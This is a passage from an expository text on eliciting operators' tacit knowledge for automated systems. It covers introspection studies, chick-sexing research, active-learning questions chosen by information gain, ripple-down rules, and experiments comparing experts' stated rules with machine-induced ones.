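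Work can also depend on knowledge divided among several people. A crane driver may stop when a colleague on the ground raises a hand, without knowing what the colleague saw. Interviewing only the driver would give the rule "stop when the hand goes up", which is useless once the colleague has gone. *Dissecting cardiac surgery* therefore looked at the whole operating team. It used clips of heart operations to prompt the memories of nine experts, and identified 33 decision points and 23 critical communications. The clips may also help with automatic skill, since an expert can watch herself do things she would not have remembered doing.

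### Reasons that people make up

A false reason can be harder to notice than an omission because it produces a complete rule, with no visible gap. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to judge the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether it had played any part, nearly everyone said no.

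Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people explain a decision, they often pick a plausible cause instead of recalling how they decided. This gives the right answer when the real cause is a plausible one, so a correct explanation doesn't prove that the person observed her own thinking.

Another of their studies supports this. Students read a harrowing extract from a novel, and some read a version without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving they found the extract, yet 86 per cent of those who read it said it had made the extract more moving. Students who read the shorter version predicted that the passage would have much the same effect as the others reported. The reports were therefore no more accurate than guesses by students who had read the extract without the passage.

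If the yard operator slows down on windy days because extra staff are out, she might honestly say that she slows for the wind, which sounds like a good reason. She believes this, so reading the rule back to her would not expose the mistake. Watching her on a windy day with nobody about would expose it, because she would not slow down.

The stockings are a special case, however, because no good reason for the choice existed and the shoppers had no practice at the task. Nisbett and Wilson accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies don't show that people can never report their thinking accurately. They had also chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better themselves at predicting what would influence people.

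Researchers still dispute the standing of the work. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call it perhaps the most cited article in recent research on consciousness, but note that no experimental programme was continuing it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the common reading of the stockings case, as evidence that introspection is untrustworthy, is mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

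### When an operator's report is reliable

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that many inaccurate reports result from asking people about things they never attended to. In their model, a person can report what is in her short-term memory, the small store for whatever currently has her attention, and some of what has passed from there into long-term memory. When she multiplies 17 by 45 in her head, she can report getting 315 on the way to 765. But when she adds 3 and 4, the 7 comes straight from long-term memory, with no intermediate steps to report. Likewise, the steps of an automatic skill no longer pass through short-term memory, so questioning cannot retrieve them.

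The model leads to practical advice:

- Ask while the operator is working or immediately afterwards.
- Ask about one particular occasion, since "How do you usually do this?" invites her to make up a general theory.
- Ask what she noticed and thought, because asking for reasons may require her to infer them.
- Keep the question open. If the interviewer asks, "Did you check the wind?", she can say yes without remembering anything.

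According to Ericsson and Simon, in most of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, researchers questioned people too late or asked questions that people could answer without consulting their memory. Ericsson and Simon also describe a boy who had learned to tell from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. He said he didn't know how the patterns differed, and when the experimenters pressed him, he gave a wrong description.

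Under better conditions, words and actions can agree almost perfectly. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment by Dulany and O'Connell in which people stated a rule and then sorted a card. In all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would. This is strong evidence that people follow a rule they have just stated, but weaker evidence about a crane driver who has never needed to state one.

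The advice also exposes a difficulty with interviews about new situations. An operator asked "What would you do if it were windy and nobody was near?" has no memory of the situation to report, because it hasn't happened. Ericsson and Simon consider it unclear how such answers relate to actual thinking. But the operator can also work out what ought to happen, and her answer may be a good decision even if it poorly predicts what she would do. For a system that has to act well, a good decision is often more useful than an accurate prediction.

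### A skill that fitted on one page

People who sort newly hatched chicks by sex are a well-known example of experts who can't explain their skill. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that they say they often have no idea how they decide. Professionals can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98 per cent accuracy, and they take years to reach their best.

For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed and watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They gave him 18 photographs of chicks' genital areas and asked him to circle the part that mattered. He circled a bump about the size of a pinhead. Once they knew where to look, the researchers saw the bump was rounded in males and flat or hollow in females. They drew the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that these distinguished the sexes.

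The researchers put this on a single instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. Untrained students and academics had classified 60.5 per cent of the photographs correctly beforehand. After reading the sheet, the instructed group classified 84 per cent correctly. A group that took the test twice without the sheet went from 59 to 54 per cent. Five professionals scored 72 per cent on the same photographs.

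The trainees hadn't become better chick sexers than the professionals. The photographs showed mostly rare and difficult types, and some made a hollow bump look rounded. With a live chick, a professional can squeeze gently and watch the shape change. She also has to handle the bird quickly without hurting it, which the sheet doesn't cover.

The mistakes are more informative than the scores. Before instruction, how hard the untrained people found each photograph correlated only weakly with how hard the professionals found it (0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82. The sheet had led beginners to make the same kinds of mistakes as the professionals, which suggests that the professionals judge the photographs largely by the same shapes. By contrast, the one-line solution to the pole task works but does not resemble what Zalar did.

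### Reasons to keep quiet

The chick sexers also had a reason to hide what they didn't know. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid them 1 cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. At those rates, a sexer who was 90 per cent sure of a chick would lose an average of 2.6 cents on it. Biederman and Shiffrar report that sexers could hide possible mistakes by classing doubtful chicks as male. They don't explain why this worked, but egg producers had no use for males, so presumably nobody checked them later. A program trained on the sorted trays would have learned to class doubtful chicks as male.

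The sexers told the researchers about this practice, perhaps because four of the five professionals interviewed had retired. An operator who still has her job may be more guarded. If she ignores a speed limit to finish on time, or silences an alarm that always turns out to be false, an honest answer could get her disciplined. If the system is meant to replace her, a complete answer could also contribute to her losing her job. Better memory prompts won't remove either risk. The employer would have to promise not to use her answers against her, and she would have to believe it. An outside interviewer may find this easier to arrange than her manager would.

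### What makes some skills easier to state

Carlson's skill and Zalar's were both hard to put into words, and both tasks had a short solution. But a chick can be photographed, and Carlson could point to the part he looked at, so someone else could compare the pictures and find a difference between two shapes. The rule needed no exact numbers, and a wrong answer about one chick didn't make the next chick harder to judge.

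The pole keeps moving, and each push changes what the student sees next. A push that comes slightly late can bring the pole down, so naming the right attributes is not enough. The students and the crane operators could describe some of what they watched, but only recordings or experiments could show exactly when to act. The surgeons, by contrast, recalled much of what they had left out once an interviewer asked about it.

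A job may contain all of these kinds of knowledge. The yard operator could state the rule about the level crossing but not the wind speed at which she slows down. Even in chick sexing, the sheet doesn't cover everything. The professionals spent years learning rare types in which the usual shape is hard to see, and Biederman and Shiffrar suggest teaching these with an album of labelled examples.

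## How questions about particular cases settle between rival rules

An operator who cannot state her rule can often still apply it to a case described to her. The yard operator couldn't name the wind speed at which she slows down, but she knew what she had done on particular trips. A learning system can use this ability by giving her cases to judge. It has to choose them carefully, because in most situations all the rules it is still considering lead to the same action, so her answer wouldn't help it decide between them.

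### Observing first, then asking

Researchers call this approach active learning, because the learner picks the cases instead of taking whatever comes. A query is a question that the system puts to the operator about a case, an attribute or a rule. Combined with observation, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Record the operator at work and turn the traces into cases.
2. List every simple rule that fits the cases. Give each rule a weight, which is the probability that it is the one the operator follows.
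3. Find a situation in which the listed rules lead to different actions.
4. Ask the operator what she would do in that situation.
5. Raise the weights of the rules that agree with her answer and lower the others.
6. Return to step 3, and stop when another question would cost more than its answer is worth.

In the yard, watching the operator left four simple rules possible, so each starts with a weight of 0.25. The rules disagree about whether to slow down when it is windy and nobody is near, and when people are near and there is no wind. If the operator's answers are reliable, asking her about both situations identifies her rule. If she would slow down only in the first, her rule is "slow if it is windy"; if only in the second, "slow if people are near"; if in both, "slow if it is windy or people are near"; and if in neither, "slow if it is windy and people are near".

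Two questions are enough only because the list is short. If the system had also kept the twelve rules that use the time of day, it would need four questions, one for each situation missing from the log, and each answer would settle only that situation. The system applies the operator's answer about a windy afternoon to a windy night because it has already assumed that the time of day doesn't matter. If that assumption is wrong, the answer shouldn't carry over.

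### How much an answer tells

Entropy, which decision-tree programs use to pick an attribute, can also be used to pick a question. Here it measures uncertainty about the rule instead of the action. If the rules have weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, the entropy *H* is −Σ *wᵢ* log₂ *wᵢ*. The expected information gain of a question is

gain = *H*(now) − Σ *P*(*a*) × *H*(after answer *a*),

where the sum runs over the possible answers and *P*(*a*) is the probability that the operator gives answer *a*, calculated from the current weights.

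Four equally likely rules have an entropy of 2 bits. Asking the operator about wind with nobody near leaves two equally likely rules, whatever the answer. Their entropy is 1 bit, so the question gains 1 bit of information. Asking about wind with people near gains no information, because all four rules slow the vehicle in that case.

Operators sometimes misunderstand a question or misjudge what they would do. Suppose the yard operator's answers are right 80 per cent of the time, and she says she would slow down in the wind with nobody near. The system multiplies the weights of the two rules that slow the vehicle there by 0.8 and the weights of the other two by 0.2. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1, which gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.72, so her answer provides only 0.28 bits of information.

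Repeating the question would now gain 0.18 bits of information on average, while asking about a case with people but no wind would gain 0.28, so the system should ask about that case first. If she answers "normal", the rule "slow if it is windy" has a weight of 0.64, which still leaves a 36% chance that a different rule is right.

More questions can reduce this doubt, but only if the operator doesn't make the same mistake each time. Someone who has misunderstood a question will probably give the same wrong answer if asked again a minute later. The system could instead ask a colleague, or describe the windy situation at night rather than by day. Each of the four rules predicts the same answer for both times, so the second answer checks the first, and a different answer might reveal that the time of day matters.

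The figure of 80 per cent is also an assumption, but engineers can estimate it by including some cases from the log among the questions and comparing the operator's answers with what she did. Frequent mismatches are a reason to give her answers less weight, although a mismatch doesn't show whether the answer or the action was the mistake.

### When another question isn't worth asking

Information gain does not measure the consequences of a wrong action. Suppose that slowing needlessly wastes 1 minute, and that running normally when the vehicle should have slowed wastes 10 minutes on average, because loads shift and have to be tied down again. If both actions are equally likely to be right, slowing wastes an average of 0.5 minutes per trip and running normally wastes 5, so a system with no other information slows down. A fully reliable answer would save an average of 0.5 minutes on every later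 trip, so a question that takes 2 minutes of the operator's time would make up for that time after four trips.

An answer that is right 80 per cent of the time would provide 0.28 bits of information but save no time, because the system would slow down whatever the operator said, just as it would without asking. Even if she said "normal", there would still be a 20 per cent chance that slowing was right. Running normally would then lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes on average, while slowing would lose 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 minutes.

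A second "normal" from an independent source would reduce the chance that slowing is right to about 6 per cent, and the system could then run the vehicle normally. If the system asks again only after a first "normal", the questions take 3 minutes on average and save 0.12 minutes per trip, so the time saved equals the time spent asking after 25 trips. A program that considered only the value of the next question would not have asked the first one, so a system that gets unreliable answers needs to plan several questions ahead.

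### Kinds of question

Asking "What would you do here?" works in the yard because the operator has only two actions, both with names. A crane driver could not tell the system exactly how far she would move a lever. For skills like hers, the system can try a movement and ask whether it was right, or set up a situation and ask for a demonstration. It can also ask about attributes and reasons.

| Query | What the answer provides | Main weakness |
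|---|---|---|
| What would you do here? | The action for one situation | The actions need names |
| Was that right? | A verdict on a whole attempt | A "no" doesn't show which part was wrong |
| Can you show me? | A complete example | It takes the operator a long time |
| Does this attribute matter? | Evidence about many rules at once | The true answer may be "it depends" |
| Why did you do that? | A goal, or an attribute missing from the log | The operator may make up a reason |

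An answer about an attribute can remove more rules than an answer about a case. If the system has kept all 16 rules for the yard, an answer about one missing situation removes 8 of them. If the system asks whether the time of day matters, a "no" removes 12, but a "yes" removes only 4. Asking about an attribute is therefore most useful when it already seems likely to be irrelevant.

People seem to prefer such questions when they are learning something themselves. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) showed twelve people two video demonstrations of each of four tasks. One task was an abstract version of making a sandwich by stacking coloured circles. The participants could ask questions before and during their own attempts, and they averaged about 41 in 25 minutes. About 82 per cent of the questions were about attributes, such as whether the top circle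 had to be green. Another 14 per cent asked whether an action was right, and 4 per cent asked for a demonstration. Cakmak and Thomaz had told the participants not to ask what the tasks were for, because nobody could explain that to a robot, so the experiment can't show how often people would otherwise have asked.

In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. Simon asked each person two questions about each task, which the researchers had written in advance. People took an average of 3.3 seconds to answer when Simon tried a movement and asked whether it was right, 7.2 seconds when it asked about an attribute, and 24.1 seconds when it asked for a demonstration. Five people had trouble understanding a question about an attribute, and without these cases the average for that kind of question falls to 4.1 seconds. Thirteen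 of the 18 thought the questions about attributes were the smartest. Simon didn't learn from the answers, so the experiment shows how people handle each kind of question but not which kind teaches a robot most.

The answers also show that a robot could easily learn a rule that is too broad. Participants could reply in any words, but most just said yes or no. One wrote afterwards, "I said yes, but that would only work for a full box of cereal." Some explained that they hadn't trusted Simon to understand more. A robot that stored only the "yes" would have used the same movement with a half-empty box. Cakmak and Thomaz recommend building robots that can interpret answers such as "sometimes". In the yard, "it depends" would be a sign that none of the four rules is right, perhaps because the log has no column for the load.

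Simon's questions could also reveal acceptable actions that no recording contained. In one question, the robot poured cereal from a direction that no participant had demonstrated, probably because its arm was hard to move into that position. This was a valid way to pour, but a system that only observed would have had no evidence that it was.

Operators can also say which attributes matter without waiting for a question. In *Learning from Human Teachers*, Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues describe WILL, a program they built that combines a few examples with hints of this kind. To teach it what a full fuel tank is, a teacher might point to the tank's capacity and the current fuel level. Hints make the search for a rule much shorter. If a rule consists of four conditions out of 26 possible ones, there are 14,950 ways to choose the four. If the teacher correctly names three of them, only 23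 candidates remain for the fourth.

WILL scored close to full marks on over 50 lessons, using advice written by people outside the research group. The teachers could already define the concepts in these lessons, such as a scene with exactly one stopped truck, so the lessons are a weak test for tacit knowledge. Wrong hints make the search longer because the program has to consider irrelevant conditions. Natarajan and colleagues found that a teacher does less harm by leaving out a relevant attribute than by naming an irrelevant one. An operator who isn't sure whether something matters should therefore say so instead of guessing yes.

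### Choosing the moment to ask

A system that asks too often may get worse answers or none at all. Cakmak and Thomaz found in earlier work that people sometimes ignore a robot's question, especially if they think it's a bad one. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) tried having the robot ask at every turn, only under certain conditions, or only when the teacher invited a question. *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* summarises the results, saying that constant questions make for a poor interaction and that letting the teacher trigger them suits people better. Letting the operator trigger questions has a drawback for a system at work, because she can't know when it is unsure unless it tells her.

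Agostini, Torras and Wörgötter, in *Efficient Interactive Decision-making Framework for Robotic Applications*, have the robot ask only when it is stuck. The robot learns rules about what its actions do. One rule might be that opening a closed, unlocked door results in an open door. Each rule has a probability, and the robot evaluates in parallel several rival versions of a rule with different conditions. It uses the most promising ones to plan a sequence of actions, carries out the first action and checks the result. If the result is unexpected, it looks for a missing condition, such as the door being unlocked. If it can't find any plan, it asks a person for the next action and then carries on alone.

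This places little burden on the teacher, who never has to explain which attributes matter. It works because the robot can see whether the door has opened. In the yard, driving on won't show the system whether the operator would have slowed down, unless something goes wrong. The system would also never get stuck, since each of the four rules gives an action for every situation. A system learning what an operator would do should therefore ask when its rules disagree, even though it could act without asking.

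### Asking during a replay

An interviewer can help the operator remember by stopping a recording at a decision, as researchers did with the film of surgeons teaching. But asking about the recorded moment isn't enough to choose between rival rules, because every rule on the list fits the traces and so leads to the same action the operator took.

The interviewer therefore has to change a detail. In case 3, for example, the operator slowed down on a windy night with people nearby. The interviewer can stop the recording there and ask whether she would still have slowed down if the people had gone home. The recording reminds her of the wind, the light and the state of the ground, which she might not imagine if someone only described the situation. But she has to imagine the people gone, so her answer is a prediction rather than a memory.

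A system can also go back over an episode by itself. Mohan and Laird's *Learning Goal-Oriented Hierarchical Tasks from Situated Interactive Instruction* describes a robot arm called Rosie that moves foam blocks around a simulated kitchen. When an instructor tells Rosie to store a red cylinder and it doesn't know the task, it asks what the goal is. The instructor explains that the cylinder should be in the pantry and the pantry closed. Rosie searches a few steps ahead for actions that would achieve this. If it finds none, it asks what to do next, and the instructor tells it to open the pantry, move the cylinder there and close the pantry.

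Rosie stores each step of the episode, then goes through it again, using its knowledge of what each action does to work out how that action helped achieve the goal. It concludes, for example, that it should close the pantry when the object is inside and the pantry is open. The colour and shape of the cylinder played no part in this explanation, so the rule applies to other objects. Rosie can learn so much from one episode because its designers had given it correct descriptions of its basic actions. It couldn't have explained why the yard operator slows down without knowing what wind does to a load.

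### Correcting a decision and storing the exception

A system can act and let the operator correct it, instead of asking in advance. The Stanford program TEIRESIAS worked this way in the 1970s, leading physicians back to the faulty step in a diagnosis. But in an ordinary set of rules, a repair that fixes one case can cause errors in others.

Ripple-down rules, which Compton and Jansen introduced around 1990, limit the effect of each repair. The system never rewrites an old rule. It adds an exception to the rule that produced the mistake, and stores the case that prompted the exception. In the yard, this would work as follows:

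1. The system normally lets the vehicle run, but it has the rule "slow if it is windy". It has stored case 1 with this rule, which was windy, with people near, by day.
2. On another windy day nobody is near, and the system slows the vehicle.
3. The operator corrects it and says that the vehicle should run normally.
4. The system displays the new case next to case 1. They differ only in whether people are near.
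5. The operator confirms that this is the relevant difference. The rule becomes "slow if it is windy, unless nobody is near", and the system stores the new case with the exception.

The exception can affect only situations that the rule about wind used to decide, so the operator has to compare the new case only with the cases stored under that rule. If the new case had occurred at night, she would have had to choose between two differences. If the cases had been identical in the log, she could have added a new attribute, such as whether the vehicle was loaded. Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, point out that a program working from a fixed set of attributes cannot add one.

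Gaines and Compton also give an example from the diagnosis of thyroid disease. A rule had assigned a patient to diagnosis 11 because of a high level of TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, but the correct diagnosis was 15. The system displayed the one earlier patient it had diagnosed with this rule. Gaines and Compton list three relevant differences between the two patients, and the expert chose one of them as the condition for an exception to the rule: the new patient was recorded as sick and the earlier one was not. An exception requiring all three differences would have covered fewer patients. Both exceptions fit the two cases, so the choice between them depended on the expert's medical knowledge.

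Compton and Jansen used this method to rebuild a thyroid system that had been in routine use since 1984 and had become hard to maintain. About 650 rules became 550 simpler ones, and the rate of adding rules rose from about two a day to ten an hour. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because people who rebuild a system already know much of what it should contain. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (2005) reports that the method also works on a large scale in daily use. One pathology laboratory's own experts wrote over 16,000 rules in 29 months as a small addition to their normal duties, while the system interpreted six million cases. These figures measure use rather than accuracy, but a laboratory would be unlikely to keep adding rules to a system that it didn't find useful.

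Waiting for mistakes is reasonable when a pathologist can check a comment before anyone acts on it, but it is more dangerous in the yard. After the correction, the system still lets the vehicle run normally when people are near and there is no wind, and it will do so until somebody notices. The list of four rules would have prompted a question about this situation before the vehicle met it.

Ripple-down rules can also come from recorded cases. Gaines and Compton describe a program that calculates the probability that a rule would do as well by chance. In the yard, "slow if it is windy" covers two cases and gets both right. Since half of the cases are "slow", two cases picked at random would both be "slow" with a probability of 0.5² = 0.25. Four cases are too few to trust the rule. Gaines and Compton suggest that experts should write the rules at first, while data are scarce and nobody is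 sure which attributes matter, and that a program can take over more of the work once there is a large database.

### Training a rescue team by correction

*Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (Brameld, Castro and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to decisions about what to do next. The system used ActorSim, a program for controlling autonomous agents, to direct fire engines, ambulances and police vehicles in a simulated city after an earthquake. It started with only the rule "do nothing". When it did nothing for a firefighting crew buried under rubble, the trainer paused the simulation, gave it the goal of digging the crew out, and selected "buried" as the attribute that justified this goal. From then on, the system set the goal of digging out anyone who was buried.

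Two features of the training tool would be useful elsewhere. Trainers can rewind the simulation, because they often notice a mistake some time after it happens, and the system takes the attributes from the moment of the mistake. The map shows only what the vehicles could have sensed. Without this restriction, a trainer might correct a decision because of a fire that the system could not have detected, and the resulting exception would be based on the wrong attributes.

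The trainer began with a small test city of 37 buildings, then moved the rules to a map of Kobe with 757 and added a rule for clearing blocked roads with civilians trapped on them. On a map of Montreal, with 927 buildings, the rules needed no further corrections. This is encouraging evidence that they carried over to a new city, but Brameld and colleagues don't report how many people the system saved or compare it with another system. The system also took one to ten seconds to respond, while the competition that the simulator comes from allows one second.

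Correction by example can split one simple rule into several. The trainer wanted the system to put out every fire that hadn't yet destroyed a building, but it ended up with separate rules for buildings that were "heating", "burning" and an "inferno", each with its own stored case. An operator who can state the general rule should be able to enter it directly.

### Keeping two bounds instead of a list

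With many attributes, a program can't list every rule that fits. Disciple, a family of programs developed at George Mason University, instead keeps two versions of a rule's condition, one probably too narrow and one probably too broad. In the yard, the narrow version would be "slow if it is windy and people are near" and the broad one "slow if it is windy or people are near". The other two rules lie between them. The system needs to ask only about cases where the two versions lead to different actions, and an answer can widen the narrow version or narrow the broad one.

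In *User-Agent Interactions in Mixed-Initiative Learning*, Marcu, Boicu and Tecuci describe how Disciple learned to plan river crossings for military units. In one case an expert chose a portable military bridge, explaining that it was strong enough and that the gap was only 12 metres. Disciple couldn't interpret this explanation, so it searched its own data for relations that might express the reason and offered them to the expert. The expert picked the correct ones: the bridge could carry 70 tonnes, the unit's heaviest vehicles weighed 20 tonnes on wheels and 40 on tracks, and the gap was within the bridge's range.

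Disciple formed both versions of the condition from this one case. The narrow version covered only this unit at this site, while the broad one covered any military unit and any gap up to 100 metres, as long as the bridge was long and strong enough. When Disciple later proposed a crossing, the expert accepted or rejected it, and the program adjusted the rule.

Marcu and colleagues had Disciple write the explanations because experts can understand a formal statement more easily than they can write one. Offering the expert a list of reasons could also help with the question "why?", since choosing from a list is quick and gives an answer a program can use. But it may also lead her to accept a plausible reason that played no part in her decision. Disciple finds many of its suggestions by analogy with earlier rules, so it may overlook a new kind of reason. The expert can then give a hint by pointing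 to an object that matters.

### Language models that choose their questions

Unlike Disciple, which needed a formal description of its field before it could ask anything, a language model can ask about almost any subject in ordinary words. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test in which GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes and then predicted their judgements on new cases. Each of the 388 participants dealt with one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

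GPT-4 either invented cases for people to judge, asked them yes/no questions, or asked them open questions. For comparison, other participants wrote a short paragraph describing what they wanted. Li and colleagues measured the probability GPT-4 assigned to each person's actual answer. By the end of the session, GPT-4's questions had produced better predictions than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons. Yes/no questions did better in all three subjects, although the result for stealing bread may have been due to chance. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less so.

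For email addresses, the written paragraphs made the predictions slightly worse than no information did. This could be chance, but some people had also stated rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A system with only the written rule would have rejected every university address, but one that had the accepted address too could have displayed it next to the rule and asked which was right, as ripple-down rules do with two cases.

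Questioning people could also change their minds, which would be a problem if the aim is to learn what operators already do. Li and colleagues found no sign of this. After being questioned by GPT-4, people judged the test cases in much the same way as people who had only written a paragraph.

GPT-4 is several generations old, so these results are a poor guide to how well current models ask questions. Li and colleagues told it to ask something informative and easy to answer, but it did not calculate which question would be most informative. They suggest adding an explicit measure of uncertainty.

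Information gain can be used to test whether a model asks the right questions. In the yard, asking "What do you do when it is windy and nobody is near?" gains 1 bit if the answer is reliable. "Do you slow down on a windy night when people are near?" sounds just as sensible but gains nothing, because the log already contains the answer. An operator's rating of the conversation would probably not reveal this difference. Repeated questions, like those in the trial at the French consulting firm, are another sign that a model is asking poor questions.

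Engineers can calculate which question is most informative instead of leaving the choice to the model. If the model writes every simple rule that fits the traces as a short program, they can run all of these programs on the possible combinations of attributes, which is quick with 20 yes/no attributes. Ordinary code can then find the combinations on which the rules disagree and calculate the gain from asking about each. The model only has to turn the best combination into a question the operator can understand, and detect when her answer fits none of the listed rules.

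## What experiments comparing the two sources found

Engineers who both record operators and question them can end up with two sets of rules for the same job, and could find out which is better by testing both on the same cases. Ben-David and Frank point out in *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models versus "Hand Crafted" Expert Systems* that such tests are rare because most organisations won't pay to build the same system twice. They also note that machine learning did better in most published comparisons, and that failed systems rarely reach the literature.

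### Diagnosing soybean diseases

The best-known comparison is Michalski and Chilausky's 1980 paper *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples*, which compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. Plant pathologists stated one set, and an AQ program computed the other from cases that pathologists had diagnosed.

The rules were for an expert system called PLANT/ds, which Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, describe in detail. It was meant to advise growers, so its attributes were things a grower could see without a microscope, such as spots on the leaves. The pathologists' rule for powdery mildew had two parts:

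- **Significant signs, worth 80 per cent of the score:** it is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and mildew is growing on their upper surface.
- **Confirming signs, worth 20 per cent:** rainfall is below normal, and the temperature is normal or higher.

Suppose a grower finds mildew on the upper surface of abnormal leaves in August, after normal rainfall and temperatures. The plant has all three significant signs and one of the two confirming signs, so the rule scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The system suggests the disease whose rule scores highest and lists any others within 0.2 of that score as alternatives.

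The induced rule for another disease, purple seed stain, has two sets of conditions, and either set can indicate the disease. One set has eight conditions, including normal plant height and discoloured seeds. The other has three: normal leaves, abnormal seeds, and normal seed size.

The shorter set doesn't mention the colour that gives the disease its name. The program could leave it out if no other disease in its cases combined healthy leaves with abnormal seeds of normal size. However, a disease absent from those cases might fit all three conditions, and the system would then call it purple seed stain. Michalski and colleagues also describe this disease in an example of their notation, which requires purple seeds in September or October. A system using that description would be less likely to mistake an unfamiliar disease for purple seed stain.

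The researchers tested both sets of rules on 340 cases:

| Measure | Pathologists' stated rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| First suggestion correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among the suggestions | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of suggestions | 2.90 | 2.64 |
| Minimum score for a suggestion | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The induced rules ranked the right disease first in about 332 cases, and the stated rules in about 244. In roughly 85 further cases, the stated rules included the right disease but ranked another above it. The pathologists therefore seem to have known which signs went with which disease. Their rules did badly at choosing between similar diseases, which depends partly on how much each sign counts. Michalski and colleagues had assumed the weights of 80 and 20 per cent rather than getting them from the pathologists.

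### Reasons to doubt the size of the gap

The system also scored the two sets of rules differently. When a stated rule had alternative sets of conditions, its score was that of the best-matching set. For an induced rule, the system combined the scores *a* and *b* of two sets as *a* + *b* − *ab*. If each set of conditions scored 0.5, the stated rule would score 0.5 and the induced rule 0.75. Michalski and colleagues experimented with scoring schemes and minimum scores and chose what worked best for each set of rules. This isn't obviously unfair to either set, but it means the table compares the rules together with their scoring. If the researchers made these choices using the 340 test cases, all the figures are too high.

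The test also suited induction because the program had learned from 290 cases of the same 15 diseases, described with the same attributes. It only had to tell those diseases apart in that collection.

The records may contain errors. In the early 1990s Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, tried to reproduce the results for the stated rules using a public copy of the data. She tested some cases by hand and could not obtain the published results, even for a simple rule such as the one for brown stem rot. Her letters and notes appear in *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992).

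The public data also contained contradictions. In 144 cases the stem was recorded as both normal and lodged (bent or fallen over). Another 39 cases gave a colour for stem cankers the plant didn't have. Edwards asked Michalski for the original data and received a different file, with 17 cases of each disease and 50 attributes instead of 35, so this was not the original either. By comparing the files, she concluded that somebody had probably swapped the codes for "yes" and "no" in the column for lodging.

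Correcting the contradictions hardly changed her own results. Averaged over the 15 diseases, the stated rules included the right disease in 83 per cent of cases both before and after. This figure is not directly comparable with the published 96.9 per cent, because she used a different scoring strategy and gave each disease equal weight.

Phyllosticta leaf spot shows how faulty records could favour induction. The pathologists' rule for this disease required normal or high rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or low rainfall. All ten cases in the public file had normal or low rainfall, matching the induced rule, but all 17 cases in the other file had normal or high rainfall, matching the pathologists' rule. Edwards could not determine which file was right. If the public file is wrong and the original data had the same fault, the program learned an error and was then marked correct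 for repeating it.

Induction may well have produced the better rules for these cases, but the surviving evidence does not support a lead as large as 26 percentage points.

### Rating lecturers and scoring loans

In *Classification Accuracy*, Ben-David and Mandel (1995) raise the further objection that the induction program in the soybean experiment had also received background knowledge from the experts. They therefore ran a comparison in which the programs learned from decisions alone.

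In one experiment, researchers asked business students to grade 100 invented lecturers on a five-level scale. Each lecturer had a mark from 0 to 4 on each of four attributes, such as the ability to interest students. The students then tried to write if-then rules that matched the grades they had given. Sixty students heard the instructions, but only 14 completed both parts to their own satisfaction.

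For each of these students, programs learned from 70 per cent of the grades and predicted the rest. Ben-David and Mandel then compared these predictions with those from the student's own rules:

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.319 |
| Linear regression | 0.533 |
| OLM, a program that learns from stored examples | 0.551 |
| Student's own rules | 1.269 |

These errors mean the network was off by about 0.6 of a grade and the rules by about 1.1 grades. The network did better than the rules for all 14 students. Recordings had also produced better controllers than students' own programs in the pole-balancing experiment.

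Most students took less than 20 minutes to grade the lecturers but more than an hour to write the rules. The form of the rules may have been part of the difficulty. Linear regression predicts a grade from a weighted sum of the marks. It worked well for most students, which suggests that many were roughly adding up the marks. A sum is easy to do and describe, but it takes a great many if-then rules to express. Four attributes with five levels each give 625 combinations, and the students wrote about 13 rules each.

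Ben-David and Mandel also treated the first version of the rules as final, whereas an engineer would normally try them on some cases and go back to the expert. They add that the students were not experienced decision-makers. The experiment shows that people's first attempt at writing down their rules can be poor, but it does not show that a good interview would fail.

The experiment does, however, provide some evidence about novel situations. The researchers chose the marks at random, so about nine in ten of the test lecturers probably had a combination of marks that the programs hadn't seen. The learned models handled these combinations because better marks generally meant better grades, so they could estimate the grade for an unseen combination from combinations with better and worse marks.

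Ben-David and Frank found that hand-built rules for scoring consumer loans did about as well as learning programs. A large Israeli financial institution already had an expert system for this task, and the researchers compared it with 36 learning programs on 390 loans, each belonging to one of ten classes. The programs learned from nine-tenths of the loans and predicted the classes of the rest, and the researchers repeated this until every loan had been used for testing.

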